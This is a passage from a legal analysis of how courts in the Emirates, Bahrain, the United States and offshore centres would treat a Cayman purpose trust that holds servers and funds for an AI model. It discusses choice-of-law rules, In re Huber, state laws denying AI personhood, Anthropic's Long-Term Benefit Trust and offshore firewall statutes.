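In the United Arab Emirates, the law on trusts varies by location. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial free zone with its own civil law and English-language courts, allows non-charitable purpose trusts with an enforcer. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone applies English law directly, with its own additions. These zones cover a business district in Dubai and two islands in Abu Dhabi. A large data centre will normally be outside them, on land where federal civil law governs ownership.

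A federal statute in the Emirates now provides for trusts outside the free zones, but no reported decision seems to apply it to a foreign purpose trust. The waqf, an older local institution, would not help. According to HCCH, the Emirates treat a waqf as a separate legal entity, it can serve only charitable or pious purposes, and its administrator is almost always a government authority. If the trustee's creditors attached servers outside the free zones, the trustee would have to persuade a court there to treat the trust's assets as separate from the trustee's own. A DIFC judgment might help, but it would not change which law governs the hardware.

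Bahrain is a simpler case because it has its own trust law. Its 2016 decree allows trusts for non-charitable purposes and repeats the characteristics of a trust in Article 2 of the Convention almost word for word. A Bahraini judge would therefore find the structure of a STAR trust immediately familiar, but no treaty requires Bahrain to recognise a STAR trust set up for an AI model.

The table covers cases where the Cayman trustee received the hardware by a transfer valid under local law and the developer gave up control. "Safe" means safe from the claims of ordinary creditors.

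| Country | Own trusts | Own private purpose trusts | Treatment of foreign trusts | Likely fate of hardware held directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | No, only substitutes | Chosen law usually governs the trust, but not property rights in Germany | Safe from the developer's creditors, at serious risk from the trustee's |
| France | *Fiducie* only | No | Courts often give effect to them through local concepts | Much as in Germany |
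| Japan | Yes | Yes, up to 20 years | Chosen law, probably | Probably safe if the term is short |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Chosen law, probably | Probably safe |
| Mainland China | Yes | Probably not | Statute allows a choice of law | Uncertain |
| Quebec | Yes, without an owner | Yes, even perpetual | Rules like the Convention's, without Article 13 | Probably safe |
| Belgium | No | No | Rules like the Convention's, with a narrow exception | Probably safe |
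| Czech Republic | Yes, without an owner | Narrow | Recognised if they have the basic Czech features | Uncertain for a model's trust |
| Romania | *Fiducia* only | No | Rules like the Convention's | Uncertain, but better than in France |
| Emirates, in the DIFC | Yes | Yes, with an enforcer | Familiar to the courts | Probably safe, but few servers are there |
| Emirates, outside the free zones | Yes, by recent statute | Unclear | Largely untested | Uncertain |
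| Bahrain | Yes | Yes | No treaty duty, but a matching statute | Probably safe |

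## The United States

American judges know trusts well, so a Cayman trustee with servers in Virginia does not face the problem it has in Germany, where a court may treat it as an ordinary owner. The uncertainty in the United States comes from the number of laws that might apply. The Hague Trusts Convention does not bind American courts, and trusts are mainly a matter of state law, so each state's courts use that state's rules to decide which law governs the trust.

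The example trust has no American hardware yet, but its trustee may want some. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and Texas has one of the fastest-growing. Suppose the trustee spends $5 million of the trust's original $8 million in Cayman cash on servers in Virginia, and a creditor of the developer asks a Virginia court to hold the trust void.

### How a state court chooses the governing law

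Most states, including Virginia, have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute written by state-appointed lawyers at the Uniform Law Commission. Under section 107, the law named in the deed determines the meaning and effect of the trust's terms, unless that choice is contrary to a "strong public policy" of the jurisdiction with the most significant relationship to the matter at issue. If the deed names no law, the law of that jurisdiction applies.

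Under section 107, only the policy of the place with the closest ties counts. If that place is the Cayman Islands, the creditor gains nothing by showing that Virginia disapproves of the trust. Some states are even more permissive. The notes to the Uniform Law Commission's *Conflict of Laws in Trusts and Estates Act* (2026), a discussion draft, list nineteen states that have departed from the model text on this point, including Arizona, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

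Section 107 does not directly cover whether a trust is valid in the first place. For that question, Galligan (2016), in *The Hague Convention on Trusts and the Uniform Trust Code*, turns to section 403. Under section 403, a trust made during the settlor's lifetime is validly created if it complies with the law of the place where the settlor signed the deed, where the settlor or the trustee was based, or where any of the property was. Galligan concludes that a settlor can in effect choose any jurisdiction's law by signing the deed in that jurisdiction. The example trust qualifies through the location of both its trustee and its bank account, and section 403 contains no public policy exception. The creditor would reply that section 403 covers only formalities such as signatures, and that the lack of a beneficiary is a defect of substance.

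California, Texas and Delaware have not adopted the Code. Courts there, and courts elsewhere on points the Code leaves open, often turn to the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, a summary of American rules by the American Law Institute. Under section 270, a trust of movable property made during the settlor's lifetime is valid if it is valid under the chosen law. The chosen state must also have a substantial relation to the trust, and its law must not violate a strong public policy of the state with the closest ties to the trust.

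The first condition is stricter than the Convention, which requires no connection with the chosen law. A Cayman choice-of-law clause in the deed of a trust with a London trustee and London assets would satisfy Article 6 but might fail in Texas. The example trust should meet the condition because its trustee and bank account are in the Cayman Islands.

### The reform projects

*It's 10 PM, Do You Know Where Your Trust Is Sited?* (Niles-Weed and Sitkoff, 2026) describes broad agreement that these rules are outdated but no consensus on how to fix them. The American Law Institute is working on a Third Restatement. According to the notes to the Uniform Law Commission draft, a 2022 draft of the Restatement avoids the "most significant relationship" test because of its complexity and refers instead to the "manifestly most appropriate law."

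The Uniform Law Commission is further along, having approved the Uniform Conflict of Laws in Trusts and Estates Act at its July 2026 meeting, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting*. Each state must now decide whether to enact it. The discussion draft, dated 29 May, predates the final text but shows the approach.

The draft keeps both of the Restatement's conditions for a trust's validity. It would also replace section 403 with separate rules for formalities, substance and the settlor's capacity. Only the rule on formalities is as permissive as section 403, so a state that enacted these provisions would close off Galligan's route around public policy.

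The draft lists what a court should consider when it looks for the closest ties:

- the trust's principal place of administration
- the location and nature of the trust property at issue
- the settlor's domicile
- the trustee's domicile or place of business
- the domicile of any beneficiary whose interest is affected
- the justifiable expectations of the people involved
- the policies behind trust law and any other relevant law.

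According to the draft's notes, the place of administration will very often be the closest connection. Under Article 13 of the Convention, judges must disregard that place and the trustee's residence, so the trustee would start in a better position before a Virginia judge applying the draft than before an Italian judge. The creditor's best answer is the second item, because if the dispute concerns only the $5 million of servers in Virginia, all the property at issue is there.

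When a choice of law fails, the draft normally applies the law of the settlor's domicile. The Convention would instead apply the law with the closest connection to the trust, which would probably be Cayman law. For a company based in San Francisco, the draft's rule seems to lead to California law. But many such companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, and American courts have traditionally treated a company as domiciled where it is incorporated. On that view, if such a developer's choice of Cayman law failed, Delaware law would apply, and its purpose trust statute is one of the most generous in the country.

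Like the Convention, the draft does not cover the transfer of assets to the trustee. It also leaves most dealings between trustees and outsiders such as creditors to other rules.

### What the states allow under their own law

Section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code permits a trust for a non-charitable purpose with no definite beneficiary. The deed can name someone to enforce the trust, and if it doesn't, the court can appoint someone. The trust "may not be enforced for more than [21] years", with the number in brackets because each state may choose its own. If a court finds that the trust has more property than its purpose needs, the surplus goes back to the settlor unless the deed provides otherwise. If the settlor is the model's developer, the developer's creditors could then claim the surplus, so the deed should send it elsewhere.

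| Law | Non-charitable purpose trusts | Time limit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code, section 409 | Allowed | 21 years, unless the state changes it | A person named in the deed or appointed by the court |
| Virginia | Allowed, following the model | 21 years | As in the model |
| California | The trustee may carry out a lawful purpose | 21 years | No provision for an enforcer |
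| Texas | Apparently no general statute; trusts for animals allowed | None set for purpose trusts in general | None set for purpose trusts in general |
| Delaware | Allowed for a declared purpose that is not impossible to achieve | None | A person named in the deed or appointed by the court |

Under section 15211 of California's Probate Code, a trustee "may" perform a noncharitable purpose trust for only 21 years, even if the deed sets a longer term. It is unclear whether anyone could force an unwilling trustee to perform the trust, and another section of the code requires a private trust to have a beneficiary. California law is therefore a poor choice for the deed, because a promise to a model should not depend on a trustee's goodwill.

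Texas law is closer to English law. Its trust code defines an express trust as one in which the trustee must deal with property for the benefit of another person, and an AI model is not a person. A Texas trust for a model would probably fail unless a court treated it as one of the old exceptions.

### Whether a perpetual trust offends a state with a 21-year limit

If the creditor persuades the Virginia judge that Virginia has the closest ties, Cayman law applies unless a trust that can last forever violates a strong public policy of Virginia.

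A difference between the two laws is not enough to violate public policy. The Uniform Law Commission draft relies on Judge Richard Posner's remark that otherwise a court would choose its own law in every real conflict, and the subject of conflict of laws would disappear. The draft prefers Benjamin Cardozo's test from a New York case of 1918, which requires a violation of something like a fundamental principle of justice or a "prevalent conception of good morals". A number that the model statute's drafters put in brackets is hard to describe in those terms.

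State legislatures have also become much more willing to allow long trusts. Virginia lets a settlor opt out of the rule against perpetuities for personal property held in trust, and Texas extended its limit to 300 years in 2021. Davis (2025), in *Uniform Trust Code; Changes and Updates*, reports that Minnesota extended the period within which interests must vest from 90 years to up to 500. A judge in such a state would struggle to hold that tying up property for generations is immoral.

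The creditor still has an argument. Those reforms concern trusts with beneficiaries, who can sometimes agree to end a trust that is no longer useful. Nobody has that power over a pure purpose trust unless the deed grants it. Virginia's legislature relaxed the rule for families but kept the 21-year limit for purpose trusts, which suggests that the distinction was deliberate. Galligan also points out that the Uniform Trust Code lists rules that a deed cannot override, including the requirements for creating a trust.

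The New York case *Hutchinson v Ross* (1933) favours the trustee. A settlor from Quebec had made a trust that was invalid under Quebec law, but the court upheld it because the property and the administration were in New York. A trust can therefore be valid even if the law of the settlor's home would invalidate it, provided its property and administration are elsewhere. But the case supports the trust of the Cayman cash more strongly than that of the Virginia servers, since the property in *Hutchinson* was in the place whose law upheld the trust.

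The perpetual term should not make the trust void. Section 409 limits how long a court will enforce a purpose trust, and a judge asked about the example trust in its fifth year does not need to decide what happens in its twenty-second. It is more likely that a Virginia court would refuse to help the enforcer after 21 years, and it might then order the trustee to hand over whatever was still in the state. The original servers will be obsolete long before that, but their replacements would also be at risk, because the period presumably runs from the creation of the trust and not from each purchase. If payment to the model may be decades away, the trustee should plan to have nothing important in Virginia when the 21 years end.

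### *In re Huber*: when a court set the chosen law aside

Donald Huber was a property developer in Washington State. In September 2008, as the property market was collapsing, he created a trust governed by Alaska law and moved most of his assets into it. Huber and his family were beneficiaries. Alaska allows such a "self-settled" trust to protect the settlor's assets from creditors, but Washington has treated trusts for the settlor's own benefit as void against creditors since the nineteenth century. Huber went bankrupt in 2011, and the official who represented the creditors asked the court to disregard the trust.

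The bankruptcy court in Washington applied section 270 of the Restatement in 2013. Huber lived in Washington, the beneficiaries were not in Alaska, and nearly all the assets were outside it. Alaska's connections were one of the trustees, the place of administration and a $10,000 certificate of deposit. The court held that Alaska lacked a substantial relation to the trust and that its law offended Washington's strong public policy against self-settled trusts. It therefore applied Washington law, under which the transfers to the trust were void. (It also set transfers aside under a separate bankruptcy rule on clawback.)

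In *In re Rensin* (2019), a Florida bankruptcy court refused on similar grounds to apply the law of an offshore jurisdiction, Belize, to a trust that a debtor had made for himself.

The policy in *Huber* should not apply to the example trust, because the developer is not a beneficiary. The developer could lose that advantage through careless drafting. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a settlor's creditors can reach whatever the trustee can pay back to the settlor, so a clause returning unspent money to the developer would expose that money. It would also look bad if the model used the trust's servers to do the developer's commercial work, because a creditor could fairly describe the arrangement as a company lending itself its own computers.

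The court's treatment of Alaska is more troubling for the trustee. The court found that a local trustee and local administration were not enough, and those are the example trust's main Cayman connections apart from its cash. The trust still has $3 million in the islands after the Virginia purchase, so it is far better placed than Huber's, which had only a token asset in Alaska. If the trustee spent that $3 million on American servers too, the trust would be uncomfortably similar to Huber's.

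A state also cannot use a statute to stop other courts from hearing such disputes. An Alaska law gives the state's courts exclusive jurisdiction over certain claims about Alaska trusts. In *Toni 1 Trust v Wacker* (2018), the Alaska Supreme Court held that this law could not prevent a Montana court or a federal bankruptcy court from hearing claims about fraudulent transfers to an Alaska trust. Delaware's Court of Chancery took a similar view in *Kloiber* (2014) and declined to interfere with a Kentucky divorce court. The Delaware court called the trust's connections with Delaware "fragile" because the people who controlled the trust could change them.

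### Laws that deny legal personhood to AI

Several states have legislated against AI personhood, and a creditor might argue that those laws are evidence of a public policy. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". In 2023, North Dakota excluded much the same list from its definition of a person. Utah's 2024 act forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, and also covers plants, bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects.

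None of these texts mentions trusts, and none appears to bar a purpose trust, which does not need the model to be a person.

The inclusion of animals strengthens this reading. Every American state allows a trust for the care of a pet, including the three that deny personhood to animals. Those three legislatures evidently see no conflict between denying animals personhood and letting a trustee spend money on their care. A creditor would have to explain why the same words mean something different for an AI model. The creditor might reply that a dog cannot tell the trustee what to do with the money, whereas this trust exists partly to honour the model's requests.

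That reply is somewhat persuasive if the deed is badly written. If the deed let the model give the trustee binding instructions or dismiss the enforcer, a court that upheld those powers would come close to recognising a legal right in the model, and a Utah judge might conclude that the act forbids this. The deed should therefore treat the model's statements as evidence of how to carry out the purpose and leave the decision to the trustee. In any case, a strong public policy in Utah matters under the usual tests only if Utah has the closest ties to the trust.

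A law like Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would be more dangerous to the trust than one that only denies AI systems legal personhood. The bill also provided that an AI system could not own or control property, and it attributed assets associated with an AI system to the people or organisations responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If the trustee kept servers in a state with such a rule, the developer's creditors could argue that the servers were associated with the model and so belonged to its developer. The trustee would answer that it operates the model and already owns the servers. The outcome could depend on which company the court held responsible, and the trust deed cannot settle that.

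### The purpose trust that Anthropic already uses

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a Delaware purpose trust, is an example of an AI developer using the form for something important to it. The company's outside lawyers write on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trust has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. The company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's shares for long enough. There is no separate enforcer of the kind used in the Cayman Islands.

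The trust has become more powerful since the lawyers described it in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share, called Class T, now generally carries the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the share has no economic rights and no expiry date. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names the other trustees as Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke. One seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left for a job at the company.

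Anthropic completed its stock market flotation on 20 November, selling about $94 billion of shares, and the founders now hold a share of their own with 50.1% of the votes on most matters (Anthropic, 2026). The trust's independence is limited because its 2023 terms let a large enough majority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Outsiders have also had little chance to check the trust's terms, because the agreement was still not public in early October, as loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

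A trust for a model could not safely give shareholders the same power of amendment. Shareholders need a way to remove trustees who are ruining the company, but once a model has done its side of a deal, the trust must assure it that the developer's shareholders cannot take the payment back. Weiss raises another problem in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, arguing that outsiders with formal control over an AI company often lack the leverage or expertise to use it, because investors and founders control the money, computing power and knowledge that the company needs. A trustee that depended on the developer for a licence to run the model would be in a similar position.

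The Long-Term Benefit Trust does not hold assets for a model, so the questions that the example trust raises have not come up. It is a Delaware trust that holds a share in a Delaware company, and there are no dividends for a creditor to seize. One useful precaution in its design is an administrative trustee, separate from the voting trustees. This is a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers meant to secure Delaware jurisdiction and Delaware law. That link alone might not have satisfied the *Huber* court, but it costs little and a trust for a model could copy it.

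A developer that expects most of the hardware to be American might use Delaware law for the whole trust. The US Constitution requires each state to give full faith and credit to the judgments of the others, so a Virginia court would normally have to respect a final Delaware judgment that the trust was valid, at least against the people it bound. The Constitution doesn't require the court to do the same for a Cayman judgment. However, Delaware law allows less uncertainty about a trust's purposes than the Cayman statute does, and the developer would have to declare at the start what the trust is for.

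## What firewall statutes say

A developer that chooses Cayman law over Delaware law also gets a firewall statute. Legislators wrote these statutes mainly to stop relatives from claiming family wealth. Much of the text is irrelevant to a trust for an AI model because the developer is a company and has no relatives. One of the relevant clauses may not fully cover purpose trusts.

### From inheritance claims to divorce

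Many countries have forced heirship rules, which reserve a fixed share of a person's estate for children or a spouse, whatever the will provides. A settlor from such a country could move assets into an offshore trust, but the heirs might later ask a court to undo the transfer. The Cayman Islands passed the Trusts (Foreign Element) Law in 1987 to stop those claims. Two barristers, Warnock-Smith and De La Rosa, say it was the first statute of its kind. They date similar laws in the Bahamas and Jersey to 1989, and in Guernsey to 1989 and 1990. The financial free zones in Dubai and Qatar later copied the Cayman model, although both zones are in countries with strict inheritance rules based on Islamic law.

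Macfarlanes' *Firewall Festival* explains firewall statutes as a response to gaps in the Hague Trusts Convention. Article 15 of the Convention preserves mandatory rules on inheritance and marriage, and a firewall statute stops courts in the jurisdiction that enacted it from applying many of those rules.

Later amendments addressed divorce. The early Cayman text already excluded foreign claims based on a "personal relationship to the settlor", which was wide enough to cover a settlor's former spouse, but it did not mention relationships to a beneficiary. Jersey added those in 2012 and the Cayman Islands in 2019. Warnock-Smith and De La Rosa suggest that the Channel Islands moved faster because more English divorces led to lawsuits there. Mondaq's *Amendments to the Cayman Islands Trusts Law* gives the example of a beneficiary's spouse, who can no longer use a foreign spousal right to challenge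 a trust. Bermuda widened its protection in 2020 and the British Virgin Islands in 2021.

### The Cayman clauses

Part VII of the Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* contains the firewall and applies to every trust, wherever its property is. Bedell Cristin's *Trusts foreign element law in the Cayman Islands* describes the same protections in the 2021 Revision, titled the Trusts Act.

Under section 89, a clause choosing Cayman law is "valid, effective and conclusive regardless of any other circumstances". A Cayman court therefore does not ask whether the trust has a substantial relation to the islands, although a Texas court might.

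Under section 90, Cayman law governs all questions about a Cayman trust and about transfers into it, including the settlor's capacity, "any aspect of the validity of the trust", the trustee's powers and duties, and any power to vary or revoke the trust. The judge must answer these questions without reference to the law of any other place connected with the trust.

Six exceptions let foreign law back in, and several of them matter to a developer.

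- *Ownership.* Section 90 does not validate a transfer of property that the settlor neither owned nor had power to transfer, and foreign law can still determine who owned it. If the developer had only leased its German servers, a Cayman deed would not make the trustee their owner.
- *Formalities.* Foreign rules on how to transfer property still count if they apply to transfers generally. The statute defines formalities as "documentary and other actions", which seems wide enough to include the delivery that German law requires. A German rule aimed specifically at transfers into trust would not count.
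- *Companies.* The law of the place of incorporation still determines what a company has the capacity to do.
- *Foreign land.* The statute does not validate a trust of land abroad that is invalid under the law there. Servers are normally movable, but a data centre building is land.
- *The deed.* An express term of the trust can call for a different law.
- *Wills.* A trust made by will fails if the law of the testator's domicile invalidates it. This could affect a founder who left money to a model's trust, but not a corporate settlor.

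Section 91 lists foreign rules that cannot make a Cayman trust void or expose its trustee to liability. One part covers foreign laws that "prohibit or do not recognise the concept of a trust". The rest covers rights that foreign law gives someone because of a personal relationship to the settlor or a beneficiary, or because of a death, and foreign orders enforcing those rights. Section 92 prevents heirs from claiming that a living settlor never fully owned the property, a claim they could otherwise use to get around the firewall through its exception for ownership.

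Section 91 does not mention ordinary creditors, who are the most likely to challenge the example trust. Under section 90, the Cayman court would still judge a transfer by Cayman law, including its statute on fraudulent dispositions, rather than by a creditor's home law.

Under section 93, the Cayman court must not recognise or enforce a foreign judgment "insofar as it is inconsistent with section 91 or 92". The judgment also cannot create an estoppel, so it does not stop the trustee from arguing the same point again. The rule is older than 2019, the date Macfarlanes gives. The contents list of the Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2009 Revision)* (2009) already includes a section 93 headed "Foreign judgments", and the transitional provisions for sections 91 to 93 refer to August 1995, when an earlier amendment took effect.

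Section 108 adapts these rules for STAR trusts. The trustee may change the governing law only if the new law would recognise the trust's validity "without any material effect on its objects" and the enforcers' standing to sue. This rules out a move to English law. Section 108 refers to Part VI, which concerns a different kind of trust, but it then amends section 89, so it must mean Part VII. The error should not help a creditor, because section 98 applies the law of ordinary trusts to STAR trusts in any case.

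### Whether "the concept of a trust" includes purpose trusts

German law does not recognise the concept of a trust. English law recognises trusts in general but does not allow most private trusts that have no beneficiary. Read literally, section 91 protects the example trust from a challenge on the German ground, but not from a challenge on the English ground or under Texas law.

Jersey's statute supports the literal reading. Article 9, its firewall, also refers to foreign law that does not recognise "the concept of a trust", but Article 4, on choosing the governing law, refers to a law that does not provide for "trusts or the category of trusts concerned". According to the endnotes to the States of Jersey's *Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984* (1984), the wording about categories dates from 1991 and legislators replaced the whole of Article 9 in 2006, when they could have used the wider phrase but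 did not. In the Cayman Islands, section 91 predates STAR trusts. When the legislature introduced them in 1997, it adapted the rule on changing the governing law but not the clause in section 91.

The trustee can reasonably argue that "the concept of a trust" in section 91 means the concept as Cayman law defines it, which English law accepts only in part. The Cayman statute applies its firewall to STAR trusts and allows their objects to be "persons or purposes or both". The legislature also had no obvious reason to protect STAR trusts from countries without trusts but not from England. No reported decision appears to settle the point. The narrow reading fits the words better, but a Cayman judge may well prefer the broad one.

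If the creditor sues in the Cayman court, which reading is right hardly matters. Under section 90, Cayman law governs the trust's validity, so the creditor cannot rely on *Morice* there.

The choice between the broad and narrow readings of section 91 matters when a creditor seeks to enforce a foreign judgment. Suppose an English court accepts Hayton's argument and holds the trust of the $3 million of English servers void. The trustee has already sold the servers, so the court orders it to pay $3 million to the developer's liquidator. The liquidator then asks the Cayman court to enforce that order against the $8 million deposit. On the broad reading, the judgment is inconsistent with section 91, so section 93 blocks enforcement. On the narrow reading, section 93 does not apply, because it refers to sections 91 and 92 but not to section 90. The Cayman court would then apply its ordinary rules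 on foreign judgments, and the trustee would be in a weaker position if it had taken part in the English case.

Under either reading, the Cayman court would reject a German judgment that voided the trust because German law has no trusts. Under the narrow reading, the court would therefore protect a STAR trust better from a German judgment than from an English one. Adding "or the category of trust concerned" to section 91 would remove this difference.

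### How the other statutes compare

Jersey's statute does not have this gap. Under Article 9, Jersey law decides any question about a Jersey trust's validity, and "no rule of foreign law shall affect such question". The article also bars foreign judgments and foreign arbitrators' decisions that are inconsistent with any part of it, so it protects a purpose trust whatever "the concept of a trust" means.

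Jersey also differs from Cayman on foreign land. In the Cayman statute, the exceptions override the clause on unrecognised trusts, so if German law voids a trust of German land, the Cayman court accepts that. In Jersey, the clause overrides the exceptions, so the court must disregard the fact that German law has no trusts, even when the asset is German land. The narrow reading therefore has an odd result, because the Jersey court could uphold a purpose trust of land in Germany but might have to accept that English law invalidates one of land in England.

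Section 14 of Guernsey's 2007 law contains its firewall rules. The questions reserved for Guernsey law, listed in Mourant's *Guernsey*, closely resemble the Cayman ones, and section 14 uses the same phrase about the concept of a trust. Section 14 covers purpose trusts because the definition of a trust in section 1, quoted in Collas Crill's *Establishing a Guernsey trust*, includes one for "any purpose, other than a purpose for the benefit of the trustee".

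Unlike the others, Guernsey's court can also refuse a foreign judgment that is consistent with Guernsey law, if refusal would protect the beneficiaries or serve "the proper administration of the trust". A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to protect, but its trustee could rely on the second ground. Macfarlanes calls Guernsey's regime one of the more robust. Warnock-Smith and De La Rosa saw arguments for and against the Cayman Islands copying this power. The islands had reason to keep pace with rival trust centres, but such a wide discretion could produce more uncertainty and litigation. On one view, it would also be hard to reconcile with the islands' close financial ties to Britain and the United States.

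Bermuda's statute is the most useful to a trustee worried about the developer's bankruptcy. Fife (2021) explains in *She sells sanctuary* that most firewall statutes are hard to apply because they exclude foreign law broadly, then make exceptions, then limit those exceptions. Bermuda simplified its Trusts (Special Provisions) Act 1989 in August 2020. Section 10 now identifies the foreign law that the court must exclude, and the ordinary choice-of-law rules apply to everything else.

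The excluded law includes any rule that creates or defeats property rights because of a death, a family relationship or "bankruptcy, liquidation or an analogous insolvency process". If a Bermuda trust held the fund and the developer went bankrupt in California, a Bermuda judge would not apply an American rule that undid the transfer because of the bankruptcy. Creditors could still use Bermuda's own rules on fraudulent transfers. Section 10 also excludes foreign law on the validity, interpretation, effects and administration of a Bermuda trust. This deals with the English objection to purpose trusts, so the statute needs no clause about the concept of a trust. The exceptions cover land outside Bermuda and any separable part of the trust governed by foreign law.

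Under section 11, the Bermuda court must not give effect to a foreign order that is inconsistent with section 10, whether directly or indirectly. Fife thinks deciding whether an order is inconsistent may amount to retrying the case under Bermuda law. He describes this as a deliberate policy to make claimants sue in Bermuda from the start. Gibraltar's test is looser, because its court compares the foreign law with its own and can accept an order if the two laws are not substantively different. An English divorce order might pass that test, since Gibraltar's matrimonial legislation resembles England's. An English ruling that a purpose trust is void would be less likely to pass if the trust was valid under Gibraltar law.

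In the British Virgin Islands, section 83A of the Trustee Act broadly follows the Cayman pattern. A 2021 amendment extended the protection to relationships with a beneficiary and to relationships by "blood, adoption, marriage or cohabitation", even if the law does not recognise them. This extension does not help a company's trust for a model.

The Cook Islands' International Trusts Act 1984 is much harsher on creditors. A creditor who alleges that a settlor moved assets to defraud must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, the standard that common-law countries normally keep for crimes, and usually has only a year or two to act. The court also refuses foreign judgments based on law inconsistent with the Act. These protections are a drawback for an AI developer that wants its trust to look like a sincere promise to a model, because a foreign judge may suspect that a settlor chose the Cook Islands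 to avoid paying debts.

| Statute | Questions for home law | Foreign judgments refused | Purpose trusts covered | Main exceptions | Latest change to the firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands, sections 90 to 93 | All questions about the trust and transfers into it | Those inconsistent with the clauses on unrecognised trusts and family claims | Yes on validity; uncertain against a judgment from a country with other trusts | Ownership, general formalities, company capacity, foreign land, the deed's terms, wills | 2019 |
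| Jersey, Article 9 | Validity, transfers, capacity, administration, powers, variation, beneficial interests | Those inconsistent with any part of the article, including arbitral decisions | Yes | Much the same, but they yield to the clause on unrecognised trusts | March 2026, wording only |
| Guernsey, section 14 | All questions about the trust and transfers into it | Those inconsistent with Guernsey's trusts law, and others if the court so orders | Yes | Much as in the Cayman Islands | None since 2007 in substance; a small one is possible |
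| Bermuda, sections 10 and 11 | Validity, interpretation, effects, administration | Those inconsistent with section 10, including claims based on foreign insolvency law | Yes | Foreign land; parts of the trust under foreign law | August 2020 |
| British Virgin Islands, section 83A | Broadly as in the Cayman Islands | Those inconsistent with local law | Probably, with the same doubt about the wording | Broadly as in the Cayman Islands | 2021 |
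| Cook Islands, International Trusts Act | Validity and most attacks by creditors | Those based on law inconsistent with the Act | Yes | Fraud proved beyond reasonable doubt and in time | Core rules from 1989, with later amendments |

The Channel Islands have no equivalent of Bermuda's statute on fraudulent transfers. According to Fife, a creditor there may instead try a "Pauline action", a remedy from Roman law that reached the islands through French customary law. Jersey's trust statute expressly preserves the court's power to make orders "relating to the avoidance of fraud on creditors". If a developer funded a Jersey trust while insolvent, a court could therefore undo the transfers under Jersey's own law.

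### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Jersey and Guernsey have both revised their trust laws recently, but neither has changed what its firewall does. The States of Jersey's *Trusts (Jersey) Amendment Law 202-* (2025) was adopted in December 2025 and came into force on 20 March 2026. Its only edit to Article 9 deletes a reference to bodies with legal personality, because the general definition of a corporation now covers them. Another edit may matter more to an enforcer trying to recover assets. The law used to protect a buyer unless it had "actual notice" of a breach of trust, and the amendment changed this to "notice". A buyer that ignored obvious warning signs should now find it harder to keep what it bought, at least in a Jersey court.

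The States of Guernsey's *Trusts Law Amendments* (2026) proposed the first substantial reforms since the 2007 law. It mentions section 14 of that law only in a footnote, which notes a possible amendment to make Guernsey law decide questions about a trustee's capacity. Beneficiaries who all agree can sometimes require a trustee to end a trust and hand over the property. Another proposal would remove that power where the trust also has a purpose, which would affect a trust that supported both a model and named researchers. Mourant's *Amendments to Guernsey's trusts law* reports that the island's parliament approved the proposals on 20 May 2026 and that officials were still drafting the legislation.

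The Cayman, Bermuda and British Virgin Islands firewalls do not appear to have changed in either year.

### Which courts a firewall binds

A firewall statute binds only the courts of the place that enacted it. The Cayman statute applies to trust property "in the Islands or elsewhere", but only Cayman courts have to follow it when the property is abroad.

Under Article 17 of the Hague Convention, the law that governs a trust does not include the choice-of-law rules of the country whose law it is, such as a firewall. An English judge who applies Cayman law to the example trust would therefore use the STAR provisions to decide whether it is valid, but would not follow the firewall's instructions to disregard other countries' laws. Those laws would still matter in England under the Convention's articles on mandatory rules and public policy.

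Macfarlanes points out that even a strong firewall has limited effect if the trust has no assets in the firewall's jurisdiction. In the example trust, only the $8 million deposit, 40% of the fund, is in the Cayman Islands.

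## How the home court decides, and when it uses the firewall

A firewall binds only the courts of the place that enacted it, so a trustee facing a lawsuit abroad would like the home court to rule first. The Cayman firewall does not guarantee this, because section 90 of the Cayman statute applies Cayman law to questions about a Cayman trust but does not reserve those questions for Cayman judges.

Some Cayman judges used to write as if a Cayman trust could be varied "only by a court of the Cayman Islands", as Mr Justice Henderson put it in *Re B Trust* (2010), which arose from a Hong Kong divorce. Mr Justice Kawaley dismissed that statement as a passing remark when he decided *In the Matter of Geneva Trust Company (GTS) SA v. IDF et.al* (2020), a case in the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands about a family trust called the Stingray Trust.

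The settlor was an elderly woman in Milan who could no longer manage her affairs. Her court-appointed guardian believed that she had never understood she was making a trust. Cayman law governed the trust, but the trustee ran it from Switzerland, where the assets were. After failing in a Swiss court, the guardian sued in Milan in 2017. The trustee contested the Milan court's jurisdiction and lost in Italy's highest court in March 2019. In July the trustee obtained the Cayman court's approval to defend the Milan case on its merits. A month later it applied instead to seek a Cayman injunction to stop that case.

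Kawaley halted the trustee's Cayman claim in favour of Milan, on condition that the Milan court applied Cayman law. He pointed out that section 93 does not bar every foreign judgment on a matter covered by section 90. He found the usual factors, such as the location of witnesses and assets, fairly evenly balanced, so the trustee's delay was decisive. He thought the trustee might well have succeeded if it had asked the Cayman court to rule before the Milan case began or soon after. A trustee should ordinarily turn to its home court "as first rather than as a last resort".

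### Clauses that name a court

A trust deed can name the courts that should hear disputes. Many offshore deeds do this badly, by naming a place as the "forum for the administration" of the trust. That phrase could mean the courts that supervise the trustee or the place where the trustee does its work.

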